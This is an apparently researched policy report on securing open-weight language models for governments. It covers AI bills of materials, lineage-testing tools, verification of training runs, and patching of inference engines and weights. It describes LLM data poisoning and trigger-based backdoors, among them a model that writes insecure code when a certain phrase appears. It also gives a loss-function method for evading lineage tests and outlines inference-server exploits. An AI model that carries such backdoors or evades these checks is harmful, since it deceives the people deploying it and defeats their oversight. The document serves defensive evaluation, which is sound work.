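| Hashes | SHA-256: 4b7e… | Yes, by recomputing them |
| Pedigree | Fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B, quantised to four bits | Partly, by comparing weights |
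| Licences | Llama 3.1 Community License | Partly, by reading the base model's licence |
| Performance metrics | 91% on a public translation test | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Datasets | 40,000 government letters | No |

The ministry can check most of these entries against the files or by running the model, but not the entry for training data. Even if the supplier handed over the 40,000 letters and staff read them all and found nothing wrong, they couldn't tell whether the supplier had also trained on 50 other documents. About that many were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments on poisoned fine-tunes.

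If the supplier later provides the training data, the ministry can use the dataset's hash to confirm that it matches the dataset on the list. But the ministry can't confirm from the hash that the model was trained on that dataset, or on no other data.

Governments have started to agree on what bills of materials should contain. In June 2025 the G7's cybersecurity agencies published a shared outline, and in May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) turned it into a set of minimum elements. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and Italy's cybersecurity agency led the work.

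The guidance sorts the elements into seven groups. One describes the bill of materials itself, including its author's signature. The others cover the whole AI system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security and its performance. For each model, the bill of materials should include the producer, version, hash, licence and training methods. For each dataset, it should include a hash, how sensitive the data is and where it came from, including how people collected and labelled it.

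The guidance gives lineage a less prominent place, in the model's general description alongside its abilities and known weaknesses. A separate element records that one component derives largely from another, and a careful supplier would use it to name the base model. But a supplier could instead name the base model in a sentence of the description, which a computer would struggle to interpret. A ministry with dozens of assistants will want to search for the base model by name when a flaw turns up in it.

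None of this is mandatory. The agencies also say that a bill of materials isn't enough by itself and has to feed into other tools, such as scanners for known flaws. ANSSI, the French agency that took part, writes in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it expects the list to change as the technology does.

The AI elements add to the ordinary software elements, so a complete bill of materials for the assistant also has to cover its inference engine and other software. In July 2026, CISA, the BSI and other agencies issued a new list of the ordinary elements, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), to replace an earlier one from the US Commerce Department.

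### How complete are these lists in practice?

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a free tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The tool collects the information available on a model's page and in its files, then scores the result out of 100.

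The average score of 54.3 overstates how complete the bills of materials are. The tool can fill in many of the fields, such as the format and the model's name, for any model, so even the lowest score was 46.6. The average for the model card fields was under 20%.

| Information | Models that had it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Training datasets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

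The low figure for descriptions may partly reflect how the tool reads model pages. The other figures are probably more reliable, but they too show only whether a publisher supplied any information. For example, a publisher who names one dataset and leaves out ten others counts as having provided it.

A better generator won't solve this, since it can't find information that nobody published. *AIBoMGen* instead creates a signed list during training, when the software can record the data and settings directly. That would leave less room for mistakes and later changes. But the system has to run where the training happens, so a ministry can't apply it to a model that already exists.

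### Testing a model's ancestry

The base model is one of the few parts of a model's history that the ministry can test for itself. The hub's records are a poor substitute for testing because publishers don't have to name a base model, nobody checks the names they give, and more than 60% of models on Hugging Face list no parent, according to earlier research cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

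Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they share a design. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. A test can therefore compare two models' weights to estimate whether one was derived from the other, or both from a common ancestor.

At the end of April 2026 the American technology company Cisco released a free tool for this, the Model Provenance Kit (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 2026). Cisco says the tool first compares the models' configurations. If these don't settle the matter, it compares five features of the weights: how the model represents each token in relation to others, the size of those representations, how the weights' overall strength varies from layer to layer, the normalisation parameters, and a sample of individual weights.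 It combines the results into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of shared origin.

The tool also compares tokenizers but leaves them out of the verdict. The StableLM and Pythia model families use the same tokenizer although their developers trained them separately, so counting it would make them look related.

Cisco tested the tool on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs. It classified 107 of the 111 correctly, or about 96%. The four errors all involved drastic changes, such as training a much smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation) or rebuilding a model's entire vocabulary. The tool therefore seems to have missed four true relationships and raised no false alarms.

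The test included only 56 unrelated pairs, so the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 5%. At that rate, a ministry that compared its model with all roughly 150 base models in Cisco's database might get seven or eight false alarms. The real rate is probably lower, because Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs.

The tool's shortcut is also flawed. Cisco says that two models with identical configurations "can be confidently classified as related" without checking the weights. But in the same announcement, Cisco correctly says that a configuration can't show whether someone copied a model or trained a new one to the same design. A ministry should therefore always have the tool compare the weights, particularly if it plans to accuse anyone.

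Bin Adil and Aamir, two independent developers, built modelDNA to avoid false accusations. It reads a sample of a model's weights, about 100 to 300 megabytes out of 15 gigabytes for a typical small model, and gives no verdict when its estimated probability that two models are related falls between 50% and 90%. In a test on real models, it identified all 13 related pairs and wrongly matched none of the 107 unrelated ones. The lowest probability for a related pair was 94%, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 66%.

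A similarity score between two models means little unless you know how unrelated models score. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements taken from Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Huawei denied copying Qwen. People argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. South Korea's Upstage later defended itself with the same kind of comparison.

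modelDNA can also read GGUF files, the format in which the ministry is likely to get a quantised copy. It matched a four-bit copy of a Mistral model to its original with a similarity of 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. But at four bits or fewer, rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. The tool can confirm that the ministry's file comes from Mistral's model, but not that the volunteer who quantised it did nothing else. For security, that second question is the more important one.

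Many community models are merges, weighted averages of several fine-tunes. modelDNA can often work out the recipe. It samples the same positions in every model, so the merged model's samples are approximately the same average of its parents' samples:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, where α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

Here y stands for the samples from the merged model, the x's for those from its parents, and the α's for the share each parent contributed. Parents fine-tuned from the same base look almost identical, so their shares would normally be impossible to separate. The tool therefore subtracts one model, usually the base, from all the others, leaving only the changes made by fine-tuning. For one model whose author had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

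But the user has to supply the list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent and listed its grandparents instead, the tool assigned one grandparent a share of 0.44. That share reflected distant ancestry rather than a merge recipe, although the tool did not classify the model as a merge.

modelDNA's other failures are similar to Cisco's. It found no match for SOLAR, whose developer had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. Distillation defeats any test of this kind, because the smaller model learns from the larger one's answers and shares none of its weights.

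### Can someone hide a model's ancestry?

People caused these failures by accident when they altered the models, but a company that wanted to hide a Chinese or American base model could try to defeat the test on purpose. Bin Adil and Aamir concede that rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers would defeat three of their four types of comparison. The fourth would still detect the relationship, but a determined attacker with the resources for extensive retraining might evade it too.

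*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested an attacker who knows how a lineage test works. The test in question gives both models the same set of inputs and compares how each one processes them. The attacker fine-tunes the copied model to do two things at once:

L_attack = L_task + λ · L_evade

L_task preserves the model's performance on its task, L_evade penalises resemblance to the original, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. On the attacker's own inputs, the similarity soon fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value. But on inputs that the original's owner had kept private, it never fell below 0.5, the threshold for a match. Doubling λ for one model barely reduced the similarity further and made the model much worse.

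Secrecy was decisive because anyone can download Cisco's tool and modelDNA and keep adjusting a model until it passes. A government that wants to check national suppliers' claims could use the public tools first and keep a private test in reserve.

### What ancestry says about safety

Governments label models by country, but a model often has ancestors from more than one. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, examined NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA openly documents that it built some of them on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own base models. For each Nemotron model, Chang and colleagues looked up the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue and counted the Qwen models among them.

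| Documented base of the Nemotron model | Qwen share of most similar models, by weights | Qwen share of most similar models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0% | 3.9% |
| Share of Qwen models in the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The last column comes from VAIL's separate, larger catalogue, which compares models' responses to fixed inputs and uses the 100 most similar models. Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documents. The shares for the Qwen-based group look low partly because its closest relatives are often other Nemotron models, which count as NVIDIA's even when they are also based on Qwen.

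The weights of the models with NVIDIA's own base look no closer to Qwen's than chance would suggest, but their behaviour looks closer. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to write some of its training data, which could explain the resemblance, though Chang and colleagues say differences between the two catalogues might also explain it. If training data is the reason, a model can come to behave like Qwen without containing any of its weights, and a test that compares only weights would miss the connection.

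Chang and colleagues also warn that similarity between two models does not prove that one descends from the other, and that descent does not prove that a model inherited a flaw. A known ancestor shows how a vulnerability could have reached a model, but someone still has to test whether it did.

The reverse mistake, taking a lineage match as a sign of safety, is more dangerous for a ministry. Tanveer's backdoored copy of Phi-2 was nearly identical to Microsoft's original, so a lineage test would almost certainly identify Phi-2 correctly as its parent. Someone who relied on that match for safety would have approved the backdoored model.

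## Can anyone verify how a model was trained?

With ordinary software, outsiders can often check that a program came from its published source code. Several people independently compile the source with the same tools and settings. If they also hold constant details such as the date stamped into the file, they all get exactly the same file. Programmers call this a reproducible build. If the supplier's file differs from everyone else's, something happened on the supplier's machine that the source code doesn't explain. This check can detect attacks on the build server, like the one at SolarWinds.

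The equivalent for a model would be to train it again from the same data and code, then compare the weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) concludes that outsiders currently have no practical way to do this for a leading model. Most developers keep their data secret, and repeating a large run costs too much even when the data is public. Even someone with the data and the money would almost certainly end up with different weights.

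### Why the same run gives different weights

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and let a = 100, b = 0.4 and c = 0.4.

(a + b) + c: 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again gives 100.4, which rounds to **100**

a + (b + c): 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to **101**

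Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In the usual double-precision format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Training consists largely of very long sums. A graphics chip splits each sum into many parts, adds them at the same time and combines the results in an order that depends on the chip, so rounding can make the totals differ slightly between chips. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes of such differences. When chips multiply two numbers and add a third, some round once and others round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed (the starting value for a random number generator) produces different numbers on different chips, and changing the number of chips can change the order in which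 the model sees its training examples. Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so even tiny differences carry forward.

Most training software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same setup, but not necessarily on a different kind of chip. An outsider who retrained a model on different chips and got different weights therefore couldn't tell whether rounding or tampering caused the difference.

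### What outsiders can check in a fully open model

Apertus and OLMo, a family from the American research institute Ai2, come with their data and training code. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues published the model as it stood after each main stage of post-training, so outsiders can find the stage where a strange behaviour first appears. They also list the exact version of every dataset.

People can review the training code like any other software. This helps guard against an unusual attack in which a developer poisons a model by changing the order of its training data. Outsiders can also search the data for questions from public tests, to see whether a model earned its score by memorising the answers.

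So far, people have mostly reproduced test results. Donaghy and colleagues tested a published OLMo 2 checkpoint, and their scores matched Ai2's wherever the test format was the same. They also adapted OLMo 2's recipe to train their own model. But there is no sign that anyone has retrained Apertus or OLMo from scratch to check the published weights.

The amount of computation alone would discourage most people from repeating a training run. By a common rule of thumb, the arithmetic required is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. On that basis, repeating the first run of the larger Apertus model would take about 1,600 times as much arithmetic as training OPEN-1B, a small model that took four weeks to train on 48 high-end Nvidia chips.

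Even with access to the training data, a few hundred poisoned documents are hard to find among trillions of tokens, and they may not look bad. Zingg and colleagues cite attacks in which the text the attacker wants the model to learn never appears in the data, and others that hide an encrypted ability which the model decrypts only when the trigger appears in its input. In the experiment with the user called Michael, a model learned to answer in German from ordinary-looking lists of numbers.

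When an open dataset is only a list of web addresses, the content at those addresses can change after the developer downloads it, so an auditor may read something different from what the model was trained on. Open models can also pick up traits from text written by other models. Zingg and colleagues note that Apertus uses such text in its alignment stage, which teaches the model how to behave.

### Does openness help attackers more?

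Zingg and colleagues argue that openness can make a model less secure. Jailbreaks tend to work better in languages that are rare in the training data, and attackers can identify those languages from published data. That matters to a ministry that adopted a model because it handles a less common language. An attacker who knows how a developer filters its data can also write poisoned documents that pass the filters.

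Publishing training data also makes lawsuits more likely, because anyone can search it for copyrighted or personal material. Some developers have responded by publishing less of their data. A developer that uses only data it can publish may have to leave out high-quality private material, which may make its model worse.

All four researchers work at ETH Zurich, one of the universities behind Apertus, so they have no obvious reason to disparage open models. The most serious security risk they describe is that anyone with the weights can study them and remove the safety training. This is also true of Llama and Qwen, so for a ministry that has already decided to run its own model, the extra risk from open data is probably modest.

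Their conclusion that open data and weights don't meaningfully help detect poisoned models is also a little too strong. Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs the weights, and open data lets investigators search for a particular trigger once they suspect it.

### A training run that anyone can replay

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn designed OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, to remove the rounding problem. Their software performs every sum in a fixed order and makes different chips follow the same rounding rules. It also derives every random number from one published seed and keeps the training examples in the same order regardless of how many chips are used. Anyone can therefore replay a training step on a single computer, even an Apple one, and get exactly the same bits.

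Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for each step and a full checkpoint every 100 steps. At the speed it measured, one of the Nvidia H100 chips used for training would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and roughly two and a half years to replay all 80,957 steps. Gensyn proposes that many volunteers check a few steps each.

The volunteers would have to check nearly every training step, because a few hundred poisoned documents could fit into a single step. An auditor who replayed a random 1% of the steps would have only a 1% chance of including the poisoned one. Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps outsiders have checked. They also describe the library that performs the arithmetic as proprietary, so auditors depend on Gensyn's own software to check Gensyn's model.

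Training this way was about five times slower than normal. The company could afford to train OPEN-1B on only a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for a similar-sized OLMo 2 model. OPEN-1B averages 25.4 on standard tests, compared with 31.9 for the OLMo 2 model. A ministry wouldn't choose OPEN-1B to draft documents, but it shows that a training run can be replayed exactly.

The published seed also leaves a dishonest trainer very little room to hide a backdoor in the random numbers used in training, because anyone can recompute them from the seed. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a backdoor is possible for some simple training methods.

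### Checking samples of a run

Proof-of-learning, an older idea from 2021, requires less computation. The trainer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier repeats a few stretches of the training and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints.

The verifier has to accept approximate matches because rounding makes honest results differ, and a cheat can exploit the same tolerance. Researchers found ways to forge records that passed the check, and the title of a 2023 paper on these attacks describes the method as "currently more broken than you think". Donaghy and colleagues add that such checks could miss a backdoor, since planting one takes so few examples.

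*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more careful version for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. The system, AFTUNE, divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. The company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes. The customer chooses which blocks to check only after receiving the hashes, so the company can't alter the saved numbers to pass the check. Secure hardware then recomputes the chosen blocks and compares the results, still allowing for small rounding differences.

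If the customer checks a share π of the blocks at random and the company has tampered with k of them, the chance of catching it is approximately

P ≈ 1 − (1 − π)^k

If the run has 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten, the customer has a nearly two-thirds chance of detecting tampering with 100 blocks, but only a 1% chance of detecting tampering with one. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest that customers worried about poisoning instead check the first group of layers at every step. The training examples enter the model there, so the check should reveal whether the company swapped any of them.

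The saved numbers from fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on 40,000 government letters would take up at least 3.5 terabytes, if each letter were about as long as the samples in the tests.

### Proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this to fine-tuning with adapters in *zkLoRA*, a system they later renamed VeriLoRA. The fine-tuner produces a proof covering every operation, from reading the example to updating the adapter. A buyer can check the proof for one training example in under four seconds without seeing the data or the weights.

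Making the proof is the slow part. Proving a single example took up to 13 minutes with a 13-billion-parameter model, including the time to commit to the numbers so that the prover couldn't change them later. If the time scales with the number of examples, proving a fine-tune on the 40,000 letters would take one high-end chip about a year. An ordinary fine-tune of a slightly larger model on that many letters would take less than 40 minutes at the speed Jin and colleagues measured on their own machines.

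Secure hardware is much faster. The processor encrypts the memory used for training, so the machine's operator can't read or change it. When the run starts, the hardware computes a hash of the training code and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. That code can record the hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. The result is an attestation, a signed statement that links the code and data to the finished model.

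Zingg and colleagues say researchers have shown this to work only for fine-tuning and for training small models. The hardware is improving, though. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at Confidential.ai, trained models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters in this protected mode on a machine with eight Nvidia chips. The slowdown came entirely from encrypting traffic between the chips. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed; they assumed the protected mode was secure and didn't measure the overhead of attestation.

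They also used only one machine. On this hardware, the protected mode blocks the fast direct route between graphics chips in different machines, so a pretraining run spread over thousands of chips would probably slow down more.

| Method | Largest model tested | Extra cost | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion parameters, trained from scratch | About five times slower | Each replayed step is exactly as published |
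| Spot checks (Jin and colleagues) | 14 billion, fine-tuned | 11–28% more training time | The sampled blocks are correct, within rounding |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion, adapter only | Up to 13 minutes per example | The calculations are correct, though the data stays secret |
| Secure hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion, speed test only | 10–13% more time, or 24% with 8-bit numbers | With attestation, the stated code ran on the stated data |

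Someone who accepts an attestation trusts the chipmakers instead of the developer. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the chipmakers were Intel and Nvidia, both American. Attackers have also broken secure hardware by picking up information that leaked from the protected area. A government that wants independence from American companies may find it odd to rely on them for verification, although it may already depend on the same chips to run the model.

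### What a perfect proof leaves out

Like a signed record of a training run, even a flawless proof can't show that the training data is harmless. It could show that a fine-tuner ran the published code on exactly those 40,000 letters, but it would be just as valid if 50 of them trained the model to write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase.

A zero-knowledge proof makes this worse in one respect, because the ministry can't read the letters at all. Jin and colleagues' system also starts from a base model the customer already trusts and doesn't check anything that happened before fine-tuning.

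The proof would prevent a fine-tuner from showing the ministry a clean dataset and training on another. Any poison would have to be in the listed data, the published code or the base model.

### What a state can do for its own fine-tune

A ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own data and machines can do the whole run twice, which is simpler than any of these methods and cheap enough for fine-tuning. Two teams train from the same base model, data, code, settings and random seed, on separate machines with identical chips and software in deterministic mode. If the two sets of weights have the same hash, nobody tampered with just one of the runs. This is close to a reproducible build, and it doesn't require special cryptography or trust in a chipmaker's signature.

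Teams that plan to verify a model by repeating its training run should first try this on harmless data, because some operations have no deterministic version on some chips. If the hashes from the two runs still differ, the teams can compare checkpoints to find the step where the runs diverged. They should also keep everything needed to repeat the run, including the order of the training examples, so that an auditor with the right security clearance can repeat it years later.

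If the ministry rents its machines, it can't be sure what the operator does with them, so it should either use secure hardware and check the attestation itself, or download the weights and repeat the run on its own machines. If a contractor trains the model, the ministry can require the data, code and settings along with the finished model so that it can check that run too.

Matching hashes don't rule out tampering that affects both runs. The hashes will still match if a staff member slipped poisoned letters into the shared dataset, or if both teams installed the same compromised training package. Both runs also start from the same downloaded base model, so any backdoor in it that survives fine-tuning will be in both copies.

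## Who fixes an open-weight model after release?

A ministry that runs its own model has to maintain both the inference engine and the weights. The engine is ordinary software, so when someone finds a bug, its maintainers publish a fix and the ministry installs it. The weights are harder to fix because no single line in them causes a bad answer, and the company that trained them may have moved on to other models.

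### Bugs in the inference engine

In November 2025, Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* described a flaw that had spread between inference engines because programmers copied each other's code, sometimes line for line. The code received messages over a network and opened them with pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data, so an attacker who could reach the engine could run code on the server. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists engines from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among those affected, along with vLLM and SGLang.

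The original flaw was in Meta's software for Llama. According to Sharma, a technology journalist, Oligo told Meta about it in September 2024, and Meta quickly replaced pickle with a safer format. Oligo then reported copies of the flaw in vLLM, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and a server from the company Modular, and all three have since been fixed. Those copies have catalogue numbers from 2025, so they remained for months after Meta's fix. A bill of materials might not have helped, because it lists whole components, not code that a programmer pasted in.

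A more serious flaw in vLLM became public on February 2, 2026. According to Orca Security, which rates its severity 9.8 out of 10, an attacker could take over a server without logging in by sending it a specially made video address. A fixed version, 0.14.1, was already available, and Orca knew of no confirmed attacks. GitLab's database of software flaws lists the problem as starting in version 0.8.3 and affecting only servers running a model that accepts video. A ministry with a text-only assistant was therefore not exposed, but its staff needed to know what kind of model they had to rule out the flaw.

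Two other vLLM flaws from 2026 matter more to anyone who downloads models from strangers. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that for some models vLLM ignored the user's choice to block code supplied with the model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes what looks like the same flaw and names the models as NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523*, from June 2026, describes a security check that vLLM's programmers had written as an assertion, a kind of test that Python skips in optimised mode. In that mode, a malicious model on Hugging Face could run code on the server.

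Version 0.18.0 fixed the ignored setting and 0.22.0 fixed the skipped check, so a ministry that wanted each fix as soon as it was released had to upgrade at least three times. Each upgrade can also change the model's answers slightly, because the new version may add numbers in a different order, so staff should repeat at least a short test of the assistant after each one.

A ministry can pay someone else to keep track of these repairs. Red Hat sells supported versions of open-source software and passes repairs on to its customers. GitLab's entry for another vLLM flaw links to ten Red Hat notices, which gives some idea of the work involved. But Red Hat is an American company, the kind of supplier the ministry may have wanted to avoid.

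### Repairing the weights

Suppose testers discover that the ministry's assistant writes insecure code whenever a prompt names a certain agency. The quickest remedy is a filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs. Here, it could replace the agency's name with a placeholder before the prompt reaches the model. Staff could have the filter working the same day, but the flaw would still be in the weights, and a misspelt name or an abbreviation might get through.

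An adapter goes further. Let W₀ be one square block of the base model's weights, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapter leaves W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin blocks:

W = W₀ + BA

If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W₀. The ministry would train only those numbers, on examples of sound code written for the agency. This takes little computation, but it may not fully fix the model. Cui and colleagues found that a backdoor designed to last survived fine-tuning that left part of the model frozen. The ministry's model might behave well on its training examples but badly on close variants.

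If the ministry retrains all the weights of its own copy, it can change the behaviour more, but it also runs a greater risk of damaging something else. It usually can't rebuild the base model without the flaw. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Only the developers of those models can retrain them from scratch.

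The remaining option is to replace the model, either with a newer version from the same developer or with a different model. This removes the flaw if the new model doesn't share it, but it also means redoing the national fine-tune. Training fitted B and A to W₀. If the new base has different weights W₁, then W₁ + BA is a model that nobody has trained or tested, and if its blocks have a different shape, the sum is undefined. A fine-tune that changed every weight has the same problem, because its changes were also fitted to the old base.

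So somebody has to retrain on the original fine-tuning data, then repeat the tests of language quality, refusals and security. The hypothetical ministry never had that data, so it would have to wait for the stranger who made its fine-tune to do the work, or start a fine-tune of its own.

New versions also arrive quickly. The timeline of major releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Zhipu's GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. A government that adopted every release would have fine-tuned and tested three times in about half a year. Most governments would do better to skip a new version unless it fixes a problem that affects them.

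### How would a ministry hear about a flaw?

CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, gives each known flaw a number and usually records which versions have it and which version fixes it. A malicious model triggers the June flaw, but the CVE entry lists vLLM as the affected product because vLLM is what the maintainers could repair.

Public records of model flaws exist, but the ones described here don't do the same job. The database that Nguyen and colleagues used flags individual models on Hugging Face, often only because their file format can run code. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that sorts reported events into incidents, where AI caused harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026) is listed as a hazard. It may interest a policy analyst, but a technician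 couldn't use it to find out whether the ministry's copy of Qwen writes bad code.

A useful entry for weights would give the hash of each affected file, an input that reproduces the problem, and the known models built from the same base. The list of models would be the hardest to provide. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face in March 2026. Alibaba can't warn the people who run them, because anyone can download the weights without leaving a name.

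Deciding whether to publish the input is also harder than it is for software. Researchers usually try to withhold the details of a software flaw until a repair is ready, but a flaw in model weights may never have one, and the developer can't withdraw the bad version. Publishing the input lets other ministries test their copies, but it also lets attackers use the flaw against anyone who hasn't replaced the model.

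### When suppliers close their models or change the terms

A ministry can move to a newer version only if the developer publishes one. In 2026, Meta, whose Llama models underlie more national projects than any other family, initially released Llama's successor, Muse Spark, without its weights. Consensus Drift quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, calling the model "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. *Life After Llama* reports concern among developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

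Meta has since partly reversed course. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). On October 15 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). But Wang said that Meta "will generally not open-source our most powerful models" (reported by Constantin, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, 2026).

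National projects built on Llama can therefore move to one of the two new models, but neither is a drop-in replacement. A team that fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama would have to repeat that work on a model nearly four times as large, or on one a hundred times as large. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, and it advises users to add their own guardrails, a task that falls to the ministry.

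The new licence is stricter than Glimmer's. Lambert (2026) lists its conditions in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Products must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a list of forbidden uses, and a company that deploys the model needs a separate agreement with Meta if its total revenue exceeds $20 million a month. These conditions also cover the model's outputs and derived models. Other developers of open-weight models now set similar revenue thresholds so that they get a share when cloud companies resell their work.

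A ministry's internal assistant would probably be fine, because the licence permits internal applications. A telecoms or cloud company that hosts a national model for the whole government could easily cross the threshold. A country that published its fine-tune would pass Meta's conditions on to every business that built on it. Lambert expects that many users will ignore the terms and that Meta will pursue only flagrant violations. That may reassure a start-up more than it would a government's lawyers.

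Alibaba's intentions are less clear. Consensus Drift wrote in early 2026 that the company was signalling a more closed approach to Qwen. But *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) still counted Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models in September. In October, Alibaba's chairman said in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence. Alibaba has cloud services to sell to Europeans who adopt Qwen, so this was partly a sales pitch, but the company kept publishing weights after warnings that it might stop.

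### Will Beijing restrict releases?

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government could reduce the supply more than any single company. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had met AI companies to discuss export limits on advanced models. RANE, a risk consultancy, notes in its summary *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the limits might also cover open-weight models. CNAS (2026) adds that the options went as far as barring public release.

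Ten days after the report, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control, although some observers thought the speech settled the question. Xi's next point was about ensuring security and control, and the phrase about openness goes back to a Chinese plan from 2017, before today's language models existed. Beijing evidently considered the releases up to Kimi K3 acceptable, but it might reconsider if a model helped attackers break into Chinese systems.

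On October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with a public consultation that ran until November 15. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The draft also bans some exports outright. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, says the banned exports include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

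CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. That seems right, though the shift is only potential. Under the draft, a ministry could keep using any Qwen or Kimi model that is already public, but a future release containing restricted technology might need a licence, even if a simplified one. The draft does not cover access through websites and online services. If Beijing used these powers strictly, foreigners could still rent the newest Chinese models but would find it harder to get the weights, which is the opposite of what a state that adopted open weights to avoid renting would want.

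Lambert mentions a few alternatives, including Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, and Mistral Large 4, whose weights Mistral had announced but not released by mid-October. Lambert estimates that without Beam and Muse Spark Open, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. A government that ruled out Chinese models would therefore depend on a handful of companies, one of which changed its policy twice in 2026.

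### What it takes to look after a copy

The cost of running a model depends mostly on its size and the number of people using it. The larger Apertus model fits on one graphics card once quantised. Meta worked with Apple so that Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end desktop computers, which might be enough for a small team. Webster writes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity, and serving a whole civil service would cost closer to that.

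Repeating a fine-tune takes little computing power. If the ministry has 40,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, it trains on 40 million tokens, against 15 trillion for the first Apertus models, so training that base took about 375,000 times as much computation as one pass of fine-tuning would. A run like that of the larger Apertus model would occupy 2,000 high-end chips for roughly seven months. This estimate scales up from the published speed of OPEN-1B and allows for its unusually slow method. A ministry can therefore redo its own fine-tune whenever it needs to, but replacing a lost base model would take a national project or one shared among countries.

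Testing takes more of people's time. At two minutes per answer, one person would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to read the 3,000 clean answers needed to show that problems are rare. A computer can do most of the work of comparing code written for different clients, because the attacks run automatically.

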